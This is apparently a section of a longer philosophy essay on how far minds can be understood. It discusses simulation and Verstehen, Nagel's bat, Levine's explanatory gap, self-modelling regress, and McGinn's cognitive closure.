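Suppose two travellers miss their flights, one by five minutes and the other by an hour. Most people can say immediately which of them will be more annoyed, although they have no theory of annoyance. They seem to do it by imagining themselves in each situation, which philosophers call simulation. If this account is right, taking someone's perspective still involves a model, because people use their own minds as the model. They imagine having the other person's beliefs and wishes, notice what they would then feel or do, and expect the same of the other person.

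Like the wooden car in the wind tunnel, this model works only where it resembles its target. Someone with plenty of savings may imagine losing a dull job and feel relieved, then wrongly expect a poorer colleague to feel relieved too. Positivist critics of Verstehen objected that people easily project their own concerns onto others, and that living through something doesn't explain it (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). People can go through a divorce without knowing why their marriage failed, so imagining someone else's divorce may not explain it either.

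The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer objected that nobody can leave their own outlook behind to adopt another person's. He thought people should instead let their outlook change as they engage with the other person. In terms of models, this means a model of another person is always partly wrong but can improve with use.

A researcher also has to describe what people do in terms those people would recognise. If she counts everyone kneeling in a church as praying, she will wrongly count a woman who is kneeling to look for an earring.

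De Regt and colleagues treat empathy as one of several skills, along with reasoning by analogy and building computer models, that may help psychologists use their theories. This suggests that empathy supports theories rather than competing with them. A psychologist who can imagine why people might act as they do can better work out what a theory implies about them, provided she knows what the theory's concepts mean to those people. For example, a theory might imply that people avoid "risk", but a participant who sees a lottery ticket as fun may not consider it a risk. De Regt and colleagues also report that psychologists disagree about whether a theory needs to fit people's ordinary ideas about why they act.

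Defenders of Verstehen can reply that reasons justify actions as well as cause them. Seeing a child run into the road causes a driver to brake and also makes braking the right thing to do. Heating a gas causes its pressure to rise but doesn't justify the rise. A model that described only causes would therefore leave out part of what we understand about the driver.

Weber drew a similar distinction using arithmetic. We can ask what the correct answer to a sum is, or how likely people are to get it right. Suppose one pupil in ten says that 27 and 15 make 32. This is only a puzzling statistic until we realise that these pupils forgot to carry the 1. Then their answer makes sense, although it is wrong. Someone who couldn't add would not see how they made the mistake, however many pupils she tested.

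But models can describe what people ought to do as well as what they do. Marr's account of the cash register explains why adding is the right way to work out a bill. Weber himself suggested studying a stock-market panic by first working out what calm, rational traders would have done, and then looking for what made the real traders act differently. His rational trader is an idealisation, useful like the ideal gas because each departure from it needs explaining.

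The reply is still partly right, because using such a model requires the ability to tell good reasons from bad ones, which doesn't come from data about what people do. But this is a skill the model's user needs, so it doesn't show that understanding people is a completely different kind of understanding. Khalifa (2019), in *Is Verstehen Scientific Understanding?*, argues that recent accounts of understanding in the natural sciences seem to set conditions that Verstehen must also meet, so anyone who thinks Verstehen is a separate kind has to show why.

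### What a bat feels

A person's own mind is a worse model of another mind the more the two differ. Most bats, for example, find their way by making high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down all day. He concluded that this told him at most what it would be like for him to behave like a bat, not what it is like for a bat to be one.

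Zoologists can find out how a bat's sonar works and which moths it will catch. Nagel argued that this wouldn't tell them what the bat experiences, because any description of how a system functions could also be true of a robot that behaved the same way and felt nothing.

In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compared two statements: heat is the motion of molecules, and pain is the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Once we know how moving molecules make the mercury rise in a thermometer and do everything else that heat does, all that is left to explain about heat is how it feels to us. We can explain what pain does in the same way: a pin excites nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres make you pull your hand away. But this doesn't explain why the firing of C-fibres hurts instead of tickling or feeling like nothing. Levine called this missing part the explanatory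 gap.

The gap doesn't prove that pain isn't a physical state. *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* reports that philosophers who think the gap can't be closed disagree about this. David Chalmers infers that experiences aren't physical, but Levine did not. Nagel describes someone who locks a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. She has good reason to think that the caterpillar turned into the butterfly, even if she has no idea how. Similarly, we may know that brains produce experience without knowing how they do it.

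Perhaps the link between C-fibres and pain is a basic fact with no explanation, which is how physicists treat the strength of gravity. Levine replied that it would be odd for a basic fact to appear only in something as highly organised as a brain.

Levine also imagined aliens who act hurt when they are injured but have valves instead of C-fibres. They feel pain if pain is either C-fibres firing or valves opening, but not if it is only C-fibres firing. Levine couldn't see what evidence would decide between the two definitions. So the gap is more than a feeling of puzzlement, because it leaves a what-if question open. If a surgeon replaced your C-fibres with valves that did the same job, you would still say "ouch" when you stepped on a pin, but we don't know whether it would hurt.

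### What can partial models claim?

Partial models can give us an understanding of what a mind does, even if no one can explain why it has experiences. For example, Baddeley's model of working memory explains why lists of similar-sounding words are hard to remember.

Models can also explain some facts about experience. The human eye has three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, called cones. A mixture of red and green light can excite them exactly as a pure yellow light does, so the two lights look the same. We can also infer that people who lack one kind of cone will confuse some colours that others can tell apart. Nagel hoped scientists would develop much better descriptions of this sort, which would convey something about seeing even to a person blind from birth, but he expected them to leave something out. Facts about cones explain why the two lights look alike, but not why yellow looks the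 way it does.

Functionalists think that once we have explained what pain does, there is nothing further to explain. Levine replied that we can still ask why a state that does these things feels the way pain does. A functionalist could answer that people once asked what makes a thing alive, even after learning how it grows and reproduces, and that biologists no longer think this question needs a separate answer. But growing and reproducing are things organisms do, so it is easier to see how an account of what organisms do could fully explain life than how an account of what pain does could explain how it feels.

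Other philosophers accept the gap but locate it in our concepts. A hiker can have a complete map of a park and not know where she is. She has two ways of thinking about one place, as a point on the map and as "here", and hasn't connected them. Similarly, we might think of one brain state both as "this pain" and as the firing of C-fibres.

Chalmers objects to this in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*. He argues that if we couldn't explain in physical terms the special concepts we use to think about our own experiences, we would have a new gap in place of the old one. If we could, a physical copy of a person that felt nothing would have these concepts too, so the concepts wouldn't explain why we know about our experiences and the copy doesn't.

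Someone who thinks such a copy is impossible won't be persuaded by the second half of this argument. The comparison to a map also has a simpler problem. The hiker can find out where she is by looking for a lake or a signpost, but nobody knows what to look for in the case of Levine's aliens.

For now, we can use partial models to understand what minds do and which experiences resemble each other, but not why there are experiences at all.

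### Can a mind contain itself?

Some people argue that no mind can understand itself because it would have to contain a complete model of itself. The model would be part of the mind, so it would have to include a model of the model, and so on forever.

A complete self-description doesn't always lead to this regress. Consider the following instruction:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

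Anyone who follows the instruction will print all of it, including the part in quotation marks. This works because the reader uses the quoted words twice, once as they stand and once as a quotation. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own code.

A system can't easily keep a complete record of its own present state. If a machine has 100 switches that can be on or off in any combination, recording all their settings takes another 100 switches. A brain presumably can't record the state of all its neurons and also have room to think about them.

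But understanding doesn't require such a record, for the same reason that Rosen's argument didn't show that nobody can understand a cell. A woman can use Baddeley's model to understand why she forgets phone numbers without knowing what any of her neurons is doing. She can write the model down instead of keeping it in her head. She can also learn about her memory from experiments on other people, and rely on colleagues who study parts of the brain that she doesn't.

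The argument does point to a limit on predicting oneself. Suppose a man always does the opposite of what he is told he will do. If we tell him he will order tea, he orders coffee. We can predict his order correctly if we don't tell him the prediction. But he can't make a correct prediction himself and then act on his habit, even if he understands the habit perfectly well.

### Could we lack the concepts?

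The philosopher Colin McGinn gives a different reason for thinking that we will never understand part of the mind. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand the theory. Monkeys are closed to the theory of electrons, for example. McGinn thinks some ordinary, natural property of the brain explains why we are conscious, and that we are closed to it.

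McGinn argues by elimination. We could look for this property by examining our own experiences, but that doesn't show us how they depend on the brain. We could also examine the brain, but we would find only things laid out in space, and he thinks no arrangement of such things would ever make it clear why there is experience.

Scientists often form ideas of things they can't see. They arrived at the idea of a molecule partly by imagining much smaller versions of familiar objects. McGinn thinks this method wouldn't help us understand the mind, because we need only more physical properties to explain what we observe in a brain. He adds that greater intelligence wouldn't help our descendants either, if they still formed their concepts by observing the world and their own experiences.

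The weak point in McGinn's argument is its assumption that scientists would try to explain only what they see in the brain. They also have people's reports of their experiences, and experiences of their own. In an essay published with the 2024 edition of his book, Nagel proposes looking for a theory that explains the facts about the brain, the facts about experience, and the connections between them. Such a theory might need concepts that neither set of facts would suggest alone. Nagel doesn't know what those concepts would be, but McGinn's argument doesn't rule them out.

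Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses being unable to find a true theory with being unable to make intuitive sense of it. Physicists can describe a particle that is in two places at once and calculate what it will do, even if none of them can picture it. We might likewise find a true theory of consciousness without being able to make intuitive sense of it.

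This is a little unfair to McGinn, who also argues about which concepts we can form, not just about what we find baffling. But in one of his main steps, he asks readers to imagine something in the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. Even if people can't imagine an explanation now, they may still discover one later.

If they did, they would understand consciousness on the ability view, as long as they could use the theory to work out, for example, whether an alien with valves feels pain. De Regt would also want the theory to be intelligible to them, and it would count as intelligible if they could see some of its consequences without calculating. Neither view requires the theory to feel natural.

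Vlerick and Boudry accept that they haven't shown that people can understand everything. Human brains evolved, as monkeys' brains did, and some true theories may need concepts that we can't form. Even if a theory of why we have experiences is one of them, that wouldn't mean we can't understand memory or vision, where partial models already answer many questions.

People also find it hard to tell where the limits of their own understanding are. McGinn mentions that in the seventeenth century John Locke thought people would never find out what makes matter solid, because their ideas of matter come from the senses. Physicists now explain much of that solidity with the exclusion principle, which also lets protons and neutrons move almost freely inside a nucleus.
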